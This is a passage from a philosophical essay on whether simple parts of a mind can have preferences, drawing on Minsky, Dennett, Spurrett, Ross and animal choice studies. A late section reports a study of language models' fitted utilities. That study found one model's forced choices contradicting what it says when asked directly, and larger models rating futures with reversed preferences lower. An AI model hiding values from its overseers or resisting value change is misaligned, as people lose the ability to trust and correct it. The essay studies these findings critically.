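Minsky explains in the draft that Newell and his colleagues avoided weighing one kind of difference against another by giving each kind a priority, and the program worked on the most significant difference first. If height always comes before colour, the order is Tall, Red, Mixed. If colour comes before height, it is Red, Mixed, Tall. Both orders are complete and transitive, although putting colour first oddly ranks an empty table above a three-block tower with one blue block. Extending a strict priority to lotteries would also violate the continuity condition. With height first, for example, no improvement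 in colour could make up for even the smallest chance of a missing block.

These priorities, however, set an order of work and are not evidence of preferences. According to Minsky, Newell and Simon put the most significant difference first because removing it was likely to change quite a few of the others. Doing something first for a practical reason, such as putting on socks before shoes, doesn't imply caring about it more.

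A difference-engine may also fail to act on a ranking that it has. Suppose the tower is three blocks high with a blue block at the bottom. To replace the blue block, the machine has to take the tower down, but removing the first block leaves the tower one block short with the blue one still there. For any k above zero, and whichever difference has priority, that step makes things worse, so the machine undoes it. Someone who inferred the machine's ranking from its behaviour alone might wrongly conclude that it was content with the blue block. Minsky calls it a severe limitation that a difference-engine by itself can't plan several steps ahead or accept a short-term loss for a larger later gain. By contrast, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes an agent that tries to maximise the sum of its predicted future utilities, with later ones discounted. Such an agent would take the tower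 down if it expected the gain from an all-red tower to outweigh the temporary loss.

### The price of a mountain view

Minsky proposes that minds compare unlike differences by using something like money. In *Magnitude and Marketplace*, he imagines a person choosing between a home with a mountain view and a home closer to work. He finds it strange that anyone could compare such unrelated things, but the person can decide how much travel time the view is worth and then compare the times. If the view is worth 30 minutes a day and the other home would save 40, the home closer to work is better by ten minutes.

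Joan, a character in the *Emotion Machine* draft, does something similar. She is in Boston and has to present a proposal in New York the next day. A difference-engine can find her subgoals, because each difference between her situation and her goal supplies one: covering 200 miles, finishing the presentation and paying the fare. But the plane and the train would both cover the 200 miles, so that subgoal doesn't determine which she takes. The flight takes no more than an hour and the train takes four, yet she chooses the train because it ends near her destination and she can work on the way, while flying would waste time on parking and security. To choose, she needs a common measure of the two journeys, in her case something like hours wasted.

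Minsky argues that mental states, however different they seem, must compete for limited resources such as space, time and energy, and that these resources are to a large extent interchangeable. It takes time to find food, and food keeps a person alive for a certain time, so measuring in food or in time gives much the same result. The value of one commodity therefore limits the values of others. Suppose it takes two hours to find a day's food and one hour to gather a night's firewood. Someone who trades two days' food for a night's firewood gives up four hours' work for something they could have gathered in one.

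Time could even supply the missing exchange rate for the tower. If adding a red block takes 10 seconds and painting a blue block red takes 25, Red is 10 seconds from completion, Mixed is 35 and Tall is 50. This ranking makes sense if someone is going to finish the towers. If bedtime is a few seconds away, though, repair time doesn't matter, and a child might reasonably prefer the tall tower with its blue blocks. Scarce resources do much to determine what must be given up to get something, but leave open much of its value. In the example of the two homes, somebody still has to decide that the view is worth 30 minutes. Minsky seems aware of this, since he claims only that the value of one commodity constrains the others "to some extent".

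Minsky then applies the idea of a market to the mind. A group of agencies could use some "amount" to keep account of their transactions, and he thinks they need this even more than people do, because they are less able to appreciate one another's concerns. Two flatmates can explain why one needs quiet and the other needs to practise the trumpet, but very simple agents can't explain anything to one another. They might still all respond to how much of some shared quantity is left. A market like this could in principle let Builder and Wrecker reach a deal, whereas under noncompromise control just passes to another agent.

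Almost anything could serve as the currency, so long as the supply is limited. Minsky suggests that one family of agents might use a chemical they can all access, and that another might use a quantity that doesn't physically exist and is only computed. In *Quantity and Quality*, he gives sweetness as an example. Sugar is a chemical with no sweetness in it, but it supplies energy, is easy to detect and usually means that other food is nearby. Agencies therefore evolved that treat its taste as a sign of success whenever a person has hunger goals. On this view, sweetness is valuable by convention, like a banknote. Minsky also warns against thinking that a drug, for example, is inherently "stimulating", because its effect depends on the role that certain agencies have given it.

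His most ambitious suggestion, offered only as a suspicion, is that the pleasure of success is itself such a currency. Ordinary speech gives this some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* notes that people often say some things give them more pleasure than others, even when the experiences otherwise differ. Whether the brain has a common scale of value is a question for neuroscience, but programmers have built systems whose parts literally pay one another.

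But elsewhere Minsky describes pleasure in a way that would make it a poor currency. According to *Pain and Pleasure Simplified*, pleasure and pain both make rival goals seem small. Someone in pain feels that nothing matters more than stopping it, and someone enjoying a thing feels the same about making it last. *From Pain to Suffering* gives the example of stubbing your toe, when the wish to escape the pain pushes all your other goals aside. A useful currency lets a buyer compare the prices of all the options. If pleasure makes the other options look worthless, it is closer to cross-exclusion than to a price. Perhaps mild pleasures work as a measure and intense ones shut out rival goals, but Minsky doesn't draw that distinction himself.

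### What a number hides

Minsky thinks this convenience has a serious drawback, because comparing magnitudes tends to end thinking. Two things become comparable only when we stop attending to their differences. In *Quantity and Quality*, he illustrates this with a sum. If you add five and eight and tell a friend only the answer, thirteen, the friend cannot work out which numbers you added. In the same way, a person who has reduced the view to 30 minutes can compare it with anything, but can no longer ask whether trees will soon block it, or whether the long drive home would leave any daylight to see it by.

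Minsky accepts that people often have to compare options by whatever quantities are available. For example, a walker who can't stay put must turn left or right, and some agencies then have to make that comparison.

In *Common Sense*, the draft chapter that includes the story of Joan, Minsky (2005) returns to the two homes. This time the country house has spacious rooms and the view, while the flat in town is closer to work and in a friendlier neighbourhood but costs more each year. An imaginary citizen asks how anyone could measure such different situations. Minsky suggests imagining how each home would help or hinder the citizen's various goals. The citizen replies that this might make things worse, because now the goals need values too. This is a good reply, because although a goal-based theory can turn a comparison of homes into a comparison of goals, it eventually needs a rate for trading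 one goal against another.

Minsky quotes a method of Benjamin Franklin's that avoids much of the measuring. Franklin listed the reasons for and against an action in two columns over several days. He then looked for groups of reasons that balanced, such as one in favour and two against, and struck them out until he could see which side had more left. The citizen might strike out the view against the longer drive and the less friendly neighbours, and then choose a home based on the rooms and the cost. Franklin still needed exchange rates, but only between a few reasons at a time, and the reasons stayed on the page while he compared them, so his method hides less than a single score for each home would.

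When even this fails, something stops the deliberation. Minsky proposes that "I used my free will" means roughly that some process ended the thinking and made the person adopt whatever seemed best at that moment. "Free will" would then name a way of stopping other processes rather than a way of deciding.

Minsky seems to disagree with himself about where in the mind these comparisons matter most. In *Quantity and Quality*, he suspects that magnitudes play a smaller role in higher-level operations. Yet in *Wanting and Liking*, he writes that the highest levels of the mind need the simplest summaries to make choices, because a person whose top-level feelings were too often mixed could rarely decide what to eat. Both claims can be true if the higher levels need rich descriptions for thinking and crude ones for choosing. He adds that a summary such as "yes" or "no" would be no use to the lower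 levels, where many processes run at once and each agent has to judge how well it is serving its own local goals.

### Whose ranking is it?

If Minsky is right that a currency lets a mind choose between a meal, a nap and another hour of work, then the person has a ranking of the three. Does it follow that Hunger and Sleep each have one too?

In *Wanting and Liking*, Minsky describes preferences as the end products of many negotiations among agencies. This places the preference in the whole person and leaves open what each agency contributed. *Enjoying Discomfort* describes someone learning to play a pipe organ with their feet. Some parts of the mind find it horrible, and others enjoy forcing the first parts to work for them. The learner may sincerely say that they like it. Minsky thinks that words like "liking" stand for the end effects of complex ways of simplifying, so we can learn very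 little about the parts from the learner's liking.

His own example of five and eight shows how serious the difficulty is. Suppose two parts of a mind, P and Q, each give every option a number, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. The totals are 13 for the meal, 9 for sleep and 6 for work. The parts could produce these totals in many ways, including the following two.

| | Meal | Sleep | Work |
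|---|---|---|---|
| First case: P | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| First case: Q | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second case: P | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Second case: Q | 12 | 5 | 1 |

In the first case, P favours the meal and Q makes no difference to the choice. In the second, P's numbers are in the opposite order, with work highest, and Q outweighs them. The person's totals are the same in both cases, so we could not tell the cases apart from the person's choices, or even from a perfect measurement of how strongly the person is drawn to each option.

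A theorist who could observe each contribution directly would know which case was true. But a number for every option isn't yet a preference. A thermometer gives a number for every temperature without preferring any of them. Hunger's bid for control of the body might rise with the hours since the last meal, from 6 units after six hours to 9 after nine. These bids can be compared with Sleep's, and the highest bidder can win, without Hunger ever comparing two options. Minsky does say that every agent judges how well it is serving its goals, which sounds more like a preference. But an agent could judge how well things are going now without comparing that situation with any other.

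A currency gives Hunger the purse it lacked in the money pump story, but it doesn't show that Hunger prefers a full purse to an empty one. A torch has a limited supply of battery power and uses some whenever someone switches it on, yet it doesn't prefer a full battery to an empty one.

Payments that changed with what was on offer would be better evidence. If Hunger paid more for curry than for soup, refused a small snack now when a full meal was an hour away, and paid less for everything when its supply ran low, we could naturally say that it was weighing its options. Minsky doesn't describe an agent that does this in either of his two sections on the mental marketplace.

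## How simple can a part be and still have preferences?

Suppose a theorist rebuilds Minsky's Hunger so that it favours curry over soup and refuses a snack when a full meal is an hour away. It would then have to tell curry from soup, value each, estimate when dinner will arrive, and compare eating now with eating later. It is easy to believe that such a part has preferences, but much harder to believe that it is mindless. Anyone using Minsky's theory to explain how a person chooses would then also have to explain how Hunger chooses.

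An explanation of mind has to end in parts without minds, or it is circular. This is a problem for any theory that builds minds out of parts with preferences, because a part can only have preferences if it has some way to represent options and compare them. If only a mind can do that, then any part with preferences is itself a mind that still needs explaining, and the parts where the explanation ends have no preferences.

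Comparing things probably doesn't require a mind, since kitchen scales compare two weights without having one. The questions are how much a part must do before its comparisons count as preferences, and whether a part that does that much can still be simple.

### Stupider at every level

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took up a similar problem in *Brainstorms* (1978). Psychologists often explain what a person does by describing something inside that reads signals, remembers or decides. Critics object that this puts a little man, or homunculus, in the person's head, who would need another little man in his own head, and so on. Dennett replies that homunculi do no harm as long as each is stupider than the system it helps to explain. A team of them can do what none could do alone, and each can itself consist of a team of even stupider ones. Eventually the homunculi have so little to do that a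 machine can replace them; in Dennett's example, they only have to remember whether to answer yes or no.

Minsky's rule about replacing complicated agents with groups of simpler ones is much the same requirement. Dennett's version makes it clear that the intermediate parts can be fairly clever. Hunger can have preferences, provided that the theorist then divides it into parts with fewer preferences, and divides those into parts with none. The dilemma therefore rules out preferences only at the very bottom, and leaves open how far above the bottom they can begin.

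### Counting the bits

One of Dennett's yes-or-no homunculi could be a detector with a single threshold, such as one that registers whether blood sugar has fallen below a certain level. It sorts all situations into two classes, "low" and "enough". If we call "enough" the better class, we get a complete and transitive ranking with only two levels. Curry and soup both bring the sugar back up, so this ranking puts neither above the other.

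A ranking with more levels takes more memory. A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. There are n! ways to put n options in strict order (for three options, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6), so a part that has to store an arbitrary order needs log₂(n!) bits. If the options are already arranged from least sugar to most, a detector only has to store which of n + 1 places its threshold occupies. That takes log₂(n + 1) bits, which is far fewer when n is large. A part that stores a separate answer for every pair of options needs the most, n(n − 1)/2 bits.

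| Number of options | One threshold | Strict ranking | Separate answer for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 21.8 | 45 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 524.8 | 4,950 |
| 500 | 9.0 | 3,767 | 124,750 |

A strict ranking of 500 options fits into 471 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. If having preferences only required storing a ranking, very simple parts could have many of them.

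Storing a separate answer for each pair of options takes more memory than storing a ranking, and the answers also tend to be inconsistent. Three options form three pairs, which allow eight patterns of answers, and two of those are cycles. Ten options allow 2⁴⁵ patterns, roughly 35 trillion, of which only 3,628,800 are free of cycles. A part that acquired each answer at random, independently of the others, would have less than one chance in nine million of ending up with a consistent ranking. A part with little memory therefore has a reason to store a ranking, which also makes its preferences consistent.

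A stored ranking does nothing by itself. A restaurant menu printed in order of quality, for example, has no preferences. To use a ranking, a part has to recognise which options are on offer, look up their places, compare them and affect what happens next. Recognition is the most demanding step. A part that ranks curry can't use that entry unless it can tell when curry is available.

A part can avoid storing a list at all if it uses a formula. Suppose that it scores each meal by its calories minus ten times the minutes needed to get it. A curry with 700 calories that takes 20 minutes scores 500, a soup with 300 that takes 5 scores 250, and a salad with 150 that takes 2 scores 130. The part stores one number, the 10, and can rank meals that it has never met before. But now something has to work out the calories and the minutes, and estimating the calories in a stew from its look and smell is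 a harder job than subtracting. (A short description of what a part does is no guarantee that the part itself is simple.)

If other agencies supply the two numbers, the part that subtracts them can be almost as stupid as Dennett requires. But without those agencies, it ranks numbers, not meals. It seems more accurate to attribute the preference for curry over soup to the larger agency, including the estimators, even though a very small part of it does the ranking.

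### When preferences are worth having

Animals can evolve a less demanding alternative to preferences, which the philosopher Kim Sterelny calls a detection system. It triggers one behaviour when it registers one cue. In his example, a cockroach runs when its hair cells register a gust of air. Enough gusts come from predators to make this a good policy, and the cockroach doesn't have to rank running against anything else.

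Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, asks when an animal would do better with something more elaborate. By preferences he means states inside an organism that represent the expected values of its possible actions, given its needs and surroundings. These states needn't be conscious or belong to the organism as a whole. His example of something without preferences is a car's air-bag, which a sensor sets off in an accident. Even if we treat the sensor's signal as a representation, it doesn't encode a value and nothing compares it with any other signal, so the air-bag has no preference for inflating. The blood-sugar detector lacks preferences for the same reasons.

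In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett argues that preferences help an animal when its capacities have alternative uses and simple cues don't make the best use obvious. An air-bag can only do one thing, but a dog's leg can walk or scratch, and not both at once, so something has to settle which it does. Spurrett imagines an animal built like a Swiss Army knife, with separate appendages for drinking, feeding and scratching its head. It would avoid these conflicts, but it would be enormous and would carry many parts it hardly ever used. Real animals reuse their limbs, so they have to allocate them. Even then, selection will favour preferences only if their benefits outweigh the burden of producing and processing them.

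Sterelny thinks that most animals could manage without preferences. The parts of a body share the same interests, so none would benefit from deceiving the others, and signals of hunger or thirst should be reliable. A fixed order of drives might then be enough, with fleeing always taking priority over drinking, for instance, and drinking over eating.

Spurrett objects that bodily signals can mislead even without deception, as when a sweetener with no food value sets off receptors for sugar. He adds that a fixed order leaves choices open within each activity, since herring gulls choose which eggs to sit on by size, shape, position and colour. And an animal that always put safety first would starve rather than accept a tiny risk for a large meal, whereas very hungry animals often take risks that well-fed ones avoid. He accepts that part of the disagreement is about words, because a drive that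 represents the strength of a need does roughly what he wants a preference to do.

In some cases, simple suppression is enough. Some sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they come across, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but they don't eat their own eggs while laying them because they release a hormone that inhibits the movement of the mouth. This mechanism is much like Minsky's cross-exclusion, and it doesn't require the slug to value its own eggs differently from other food.

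By Spurrett's conditions, an agent like Grasp in Minsky's child has no use for preferences, because it does one job when another agent switches it on. The conditions begin to hold where several agencies compete for the same hand, as Builder and Wrecker do. Minsky gives the agents above them no values to compare and settles the conflict by noncompromise. On Spurrett's argument, this will often waste opportunities that a ranking would use.

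Spurrett's best example of how little machinery such a ranking takes comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which a program learns from rewards what to do in each situation. Consider a program with two situations, hungry and thirsty, and two actions, eating and drinking. It can store four numbers, each estimating the reward for one action in one situation. Suppose the estimate for eating when hungry is 4, and the program eats and receives a reward of 10. The reward is 6 more than the estimate, so the program raises the estimate by a fraction of the difference, say a tenth, to 4.6. (Full versions also count the rewards predicted to follow later.) After enough trials, the estimate is higher for eating when the program is hungry and for drinking when it is thirsty, and the program picks the action with the higher estimate.

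Spurrett calls methods of this kind an existence proof that preferences can work without beliefs. The program is "model-free", meaning that it does not represent how one situation leads to another. Although it is much simpler than a mind, it still ranks its actions, and the ranking changes with its needs and governs what it does.

Spurrett himself warns that programs like this often get a lot of help. One that learns chess doesn't have to tell a bishop from a pawn by looking, because the programmer supplies the position of every piece. Our four-number program is likewise told whether it is hungry, so it doesn't have to do the work of detecting hunger. The calorie formula left out the same kind of work. But detecting a need can be fairly crude, and the objection is much stronger against a part that has to recognise curry than against one that has to recognise thirst.

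Spurrett expects real animals' preferences to be patchy. Nervous systems tend to encode quantities relative to a shifting baseline, which distorts comparisons. They also group options to save effort, and in emergencies they may skip the comparison. An animal with a varied diet and an otherwise simple life might rank its foods in detail, yet switch between feeding and resting by a cruder process that involves no comparison. Its ranking of foods would then be complete, but it would have many gaps in its preferences between activities.

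### Ross on bugs and people

Spurrett looks for preferences inside the animal, whereas Ross (2006), in *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves*, counts any system as an economic agent as long as its behaviour fits a small set of consistency axioms. Simplicity helps a system meet this standard. Ross argues in *Why people are atypical agents* (2002) that simple systems governed by goals and feedback, such as insects, should be the model cases of agency, and that people are agents only "by extension", as countries and corporations are.

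His reason is that a person's preferences can change over time. Someone may love cigarettes at twenty and detest them at fifty, so no single ranking covers their whole life. Ross thinks that this problem doesn't arise for an insect, and that a single economic agent can represent it fairly neatly throughout its life. A human being matches any particular economic agent only for a while, much as a country follows one policy until the government changes.

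If Ross is right, the simplest parts would be the best economic agents, which seems to remove the dilemma. But he explicitly denies that complex agents such as people are made up of simple, insect-like ones, even though he thinks that for many purposes we have to model a person as a bargaining community. His argument supports only the claim that a simple system can be an economic agent.

The claim about insects is also open to challenge. Spurrett lists bees, flies, cockroaches and ants among the animals that can learn from reward. A bee that keeps finding blue flowers empty and yellow ones full may come to choose yellow, which looks like a reversal of preference. Ross could answer that the bee wanted sugar all along and has only learned where to find it. But the same answer would work for a smoker who always wanted to be healthy and quits after reading about lung cancer. Whether a ranking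 has changed depends on whether the options are described as things like flowers and cigarettes or as ends like sugar and health. Ross can still say that an insect has fewer ends to be redescribed in this way, which is probably true, but that makes the contrast with people a matter of degree.

An insect's preferences could be stable without being consistent, because it could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A every day of its life. Ross needs his model agents to be consistent as well, and biologists have tested whether insects are.

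### Bees, worms and slime moulds

Sharoni Shafir gave fifteen honeybees choices between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they held. Bees don't make the same choice every time, so he looked at which flower in each pair a bee chose more often. *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994) reports that three of the bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. The other twelve chose consistently enough to fit a fixed value for each flower. Shafir's result depends on an assumption about how the bees ranked the flowers.

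Shafir thinks the cycles arise because bees compare flowers one feature at a time instead of giving each flower an overall value.

| Flower | Sugar water (microlitres) | Depth (millimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a bee chooses the flower with more sugar water when two flowers differ in depth by less than 5 millimetres, and the shallower flower when the difference is larger. If flowers A, B, C and D each hold less sugar water than the one before, and differ from it in depth by less than 5 millimetres, the bee will prefer A to B, B to C and C to D. But if D is 6 millimetres shallower than A, the bee will prefer D to A. This rule is simpler than a formula that weighs sugar against depth because it needs no exchange rate between them, but the lack of an exchange rate is also why the bee's preferences can form a cycle.

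Only three of the fifteen bees were inconsistent, but the other twelve may also have compared feature by feature, since that method doesn't always produce a cycle. Another test adds a poor third option, a decoy, to see whether it changes the choice between the first two. Suppose a bee chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%. If each flower has a fixed value, we might expect a decoy that takes 10% of the visits to draw from both in proportion, leaving 54% for A and 36% for B. A split of 57% and 33% would change the ratio. A split of 63% and 27% would be stranger, because adding a worse option would have increased A's share of all visits.

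Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, found that adding a relatively unattractive third option changed how both species chose between the original two. The animals shifted towards whichever of the two was more similar to the new option. The jays also chose that option more often in absolute terms than when only two were available. Both results mean that a ranking of A and B taken from one set of options may not hold in another, though neither result shows cyclic preferences.

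Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, tested whether irrational choices depend on having a brain. They studied a slime mould, *Physarum polycephalum*, which is a single giant cell with no neurons. Yong describes the experiment in *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*. The mould could go to a dish with 3% oatmeal in the dark or one with 5% oatmeal in bright light, which damages it, and it chose each about equally often. When the researchers added a dish with 1% oatmeal in the dark, few moulds went for it, but about 80% now chose the 3% dish and only about 20% the 5% dish.

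Beekman and Latty's later review, *Brainless but Multi-Headed* (2015), concludes that slime moulds compare options with one another instead of giving each an absolute value, and that neurons are not the cause. It also reports another experiment in which moulds seemed to trade food off against light at a particular ratio, since they would forage in the light only when the food there was five times as concentrated. That ratio can't be fixed, however, because in the decoy experiment 5 to 3 was enough for an even split. Hunger might explain some of the difference, since Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes the moulds in the decoy experiment as starved.

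The slime mould is particularly interesting for a theory like Minsky's because biologists have some idea of how it chooses. Every region of the cell contracts and relaxes rhythmically, faster when it touches food and slower in bright light, and responds to its neighbours. These pulses push fluid around until the whole mould flows one way. No region needs to represent both dishes. *Decision-making without a brain* (Reid, MacDonald and colleagues, 2016) reports that the whole organism can nevertheless compare the quality of several options and combine information from repeated samples. The mould as a whole therefore has something that at least resembles a preference, although its parts only pulse at different speeds.

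Roundworms provide a clearer example of circular preferences. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms preferred the odour of trimethylthiazole to that of isoamyl alcohol, and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A population can show such a cycle even when every individual's preferences are consistent, but the researchers ruled out that explanation. They trace the effect to single sensory neurons. They also adjusted the doses until a combination reliably produced the cycle, so the result shows that such a simple animal can have circular preferences, not that it usually does.

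Bateson (2002) gave starlings choices among food rewards that varied by different amounts, and found no violations of transitivity. Adding a third option did not make either of the others more popular in absolute terms, though the birds favoured their first choice over their second more strongly when all three were available. Hemingway (2021) notes that researchers have also found decoy effects in frogs and fish, but that the conditions that produce them are still poorly understood. Beekman and Latty list individual ants among the animals that decoys can sway, yet according to *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, house-hunting ant colonies are immune to them in some situations, so a group can apparently be more consistent than its members.

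These tests may also fail an animal whose preferences are consistent. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows mathematically that an animal can violate transitivity while getting food at the highest possible rate, because the options in front of it may carry information about what will be available soon, and an option it passes over now may soon be gone. Its ranking of flowers would then look circular to an experimenter, even though it was consistently maximising its food intake. Changes in hunger can also create the appearance of a cycle, if an animal compares A with B when it is starving, B with C an hour later and C with A when it is nearly full.

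The evidence supports Ross's choice of insects as model agents less well than he might hope, but it doesn't refute it. Most of Shafir's bees were consistent, and Ross allows that economists can handle limited, local contradictions. He would stop calling a system an agent only if its behaviour were contradictory throughout, which nobody has shown for bees.

### Larger language models

If a lack of machinery causes cycles, systems with more machinery should have fewer cycles. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. They used 23 models of widely varying size, all now superseded. Each model was shown pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had to name the one it preferred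 by answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders.

They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and estimated these so that the probability of choosing x over y came as close as possible to

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if x has an average of 1 and y an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. This allows for some noise in the answers but not for systematic cycles. The better the formula predicts answers that the researchers left out when fitting it, the more the model behaves as though it had a single ranking.

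The formula fitted larger models better. The researchers also sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles. The share of sets with cycles fell below 1% in the largest models. A model that settled each pair by tossing a coin would produce cycles in 25% of sets, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The median person who answered the holiday questionnaire was inconsistent in about 7% of sets. This doesn't show that the models are more rational than people, because the holiday packages resembled one another, whereas many of Mazeika's outcomes differ so much that a rough sense of good and bad would sort them.

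Still, consistency over 500 outcomes is more than a ranking by one feature would usually give, and the models also showed some signs of using their rankings. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. Simple statistical readouts of a model's internal activity predicted the fitted utilities, more accurately in larger models, which suggests that the ranking isn't only a pattern in the answers.

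The models had no way to answer that two outcomes were equally good or that they couldn't compare them, so these measurements can't distinguish Ana's complete ranking from Ben's gaps. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness, but a chooser who is indifferent between two options has a complete preference over them. Combining the two orders of each question also makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent, because it comes out at 50% for each outcome. Some of the apparent growth in decisiveness could therefore come from larger models doing this less often.

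The results can also depend on how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues calculate from GPT-4o's answers that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. They take the calculation to reveal hidden values. One could equally say that the model has two dispositions, one for forced choices and another for direct questions, and that the experiment measured only the first. We would have the same doubt about a person who behaved this way.

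The study provides little evidence about whether these rankings last. Its most relevant measurement is of how models rate futures in which their own preferences have reversed. Larger models rated large reversals lower, but this doesn't show that their preferences stay the same.

### Breadth, consistency and stability

Much of the disagreement about simple parts comes from confusing three properties that can vary separately: how many options a part ranks, whether its ranking is consistent or circular, and whether that ranking changes.

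| Kind of part | How many options it ranks | How consistent | How stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with one threshold | Two classes | Can't form a cycle | Fixed unless the threshold moves |
| Part that reads one quantity | As many levels as it can tell apart | No cycles except through noise | Usually fixed |
| Part that compares several features separately | Many | Cycles and decoy effects possible | Can change with needs |
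| Part that learns values on a common scale | Many, if it can recognise them | No cycles while the values stay put | Changes with experience |
| Whole person | Very many, with gaps | Often inconsistent on hard comparisons | Changes over a lifetime |

Only breadth grows fairly steadily down the table. Consistency starts out perfect, because preferences between two classes can't form a cycle. It is most at risk in parts that register several features but have no way to weigh them against each other. A common scale can restore it, which may be part of what happens in the larger language models, though the experiments can't establish this. Stability mostly declines, because learning can change a part's preferences. Ross is right that simple systems have an advantage here, but a detector is stable because it has almost no preferences to change.

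Even a part that reads one quantity can violate the axioms slightly. Suppose it can tell two drinks apart only if they differ by at least two grams of sugar. It will treat 10 grams and 11 as equally good, and 11 and 12 as equally good, but prefer 12 to 10. This breaks transitivity as economists define it, but no trader could exploit it as the trader exploited Carla, because the strict preferences don't form a cycle.

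If any consistent ranking counts as a preference, as it does for Ross, a part with a single threshold can have preferences. Spurrett requires values that the part compares with one another and that affect what happens. A part would meet this standard if it held one value for eating and another for drinking, adjusted them as needs changed, and passed control to the higher one. The detectors that feed it would have no preferences, so the theorist could break it down as Dennett requires. Such a part is very simple, and using it to explain a mind is not circular.

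Its preferences are correspondingly narrow. They cover eating, drinking and perhaps a few other actions, but not the vast set of lotteries that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. The dilemma returns when a theorist wants the same part to do more, such as rank curry now against a dinner party on Friday with a one-in-ten chance of rain. Hunger would have to recognise invitations, keep track of days and estimate probabilities, and each ability would need its own explanation.

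## When is it more than a manner of speaking to call a part an agent?

A part that stores one value for eating and another for drinking has preferences by Spurrett's standard. But theorists usually can't see what a part of a mind stores, so they have to go by what it does, and they can describe almost any behaviour as the pursuit of something. They therefore need a way to tell whether "Hunger wants food" reveals something about Hunger or is only a convenient way of talking.

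### Fitting a utility function to anything

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a recipe for a utility function that fits any behaviour. In each situation, it assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else the system could have done. The system then always picks the act with the highest number. The recipe works for a falling stone, and even for Carla's circular lunch preferences, because it scores each meal separately on each menu. Some people therefore worry that theorems about utility functions prove too much, because if every system has a utility function that fits it, we learn nothing about Hunger by finding one that fits Hunger.

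But having no cycles is a demanding condition. A static electric field meets a comparable one, because the energy it takes to push an electron through it depends only on where the electron starts and finishes. A round trip therefore takes no energy overall, and a single number for each place, the potential, accounts for every push. Most imaginable fields of force aren't like this. A whirlpool, for example, pushes a cork forwards all the way round and back to where it started. No numbers assigned to points on the water could account for that, just as no numbers assigned to the three meals can represent Carla's preferences.

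Each side is right about a different description of the options. If the options are curry, soup and salad, choices from different menus can conflict. They can't conflict if the description of each option includes the rest of the menu, because then any behaviour fits some ranking. So a theorist has to decide what counts as an option before looking at the choices. The claim that hunger ranks meals by calories, even on menus that nobody has tried yet, could then turn out to be false.

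Passing this test still doesn't make something an agent in any interesting sense, since a ball on a slope has a consistent ranking too.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, answers by asking how well the description predicts. He describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the system is made of. The design stance assumes that the system will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though they would need physics if someone filled it with liquid helium. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and expects it to act accordingly.

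Dennett holds that something really does have beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in a great many cases. Whether the strategy works is an objective matter, but the only way to find out is to try it. He compares it with astrology. If horoscopes predicted some people's lives, we could call those people "astrological systems", but as far as anyone knows there aren't any.

The intentional stance works on many things. We can say that a clam keeps its shell shut because it believes there is danger, and that a thermostat turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. Hunger would easily qualify as an agent by this standard, but so would clams, thermostats and lightning.

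Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett describes an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians intelligent enough to predict everything people do from physics alone, including the trades on Wall Street, would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to people. If talk of desires is only a shortcut for those who can't do the physics, then whether Hunger is an agent seems to depend on whether the observer can do the physics.

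Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that we can be justified in explaining behaviour by wants even when we know the chemistry behind it. An animal may look for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Chemistry can explain each episode more deeply than "it wanted food" does, but no single chemical explanation covers all of these episodes and no others. They belong together because each is a way of getting food, which a Martian who explained them one at a time would miss.

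Bennett calls this the unity condition, and thinks Dennett should have made it an explicit requirement. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one response explain all of this behavior, so a desire would add nothing to the explanation. Thermostats fail the condition for the same reason. Bennett points out that although the condition is a matter of degree, some things can still fail it completely.

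To apply the unity condition to Minsky's parts, we can look for a part that produces the same result in different ways. A single learned connection could explain how Work keeps Minsky awake with the fantasy about Professor Challenger. But if Work also sometimes sent him to make coffee or had him open a window, depending on what was possible, these actions would have nothing in common except that they keep him awake. There would then be a good case for saying that Work was trying to keep him awake.

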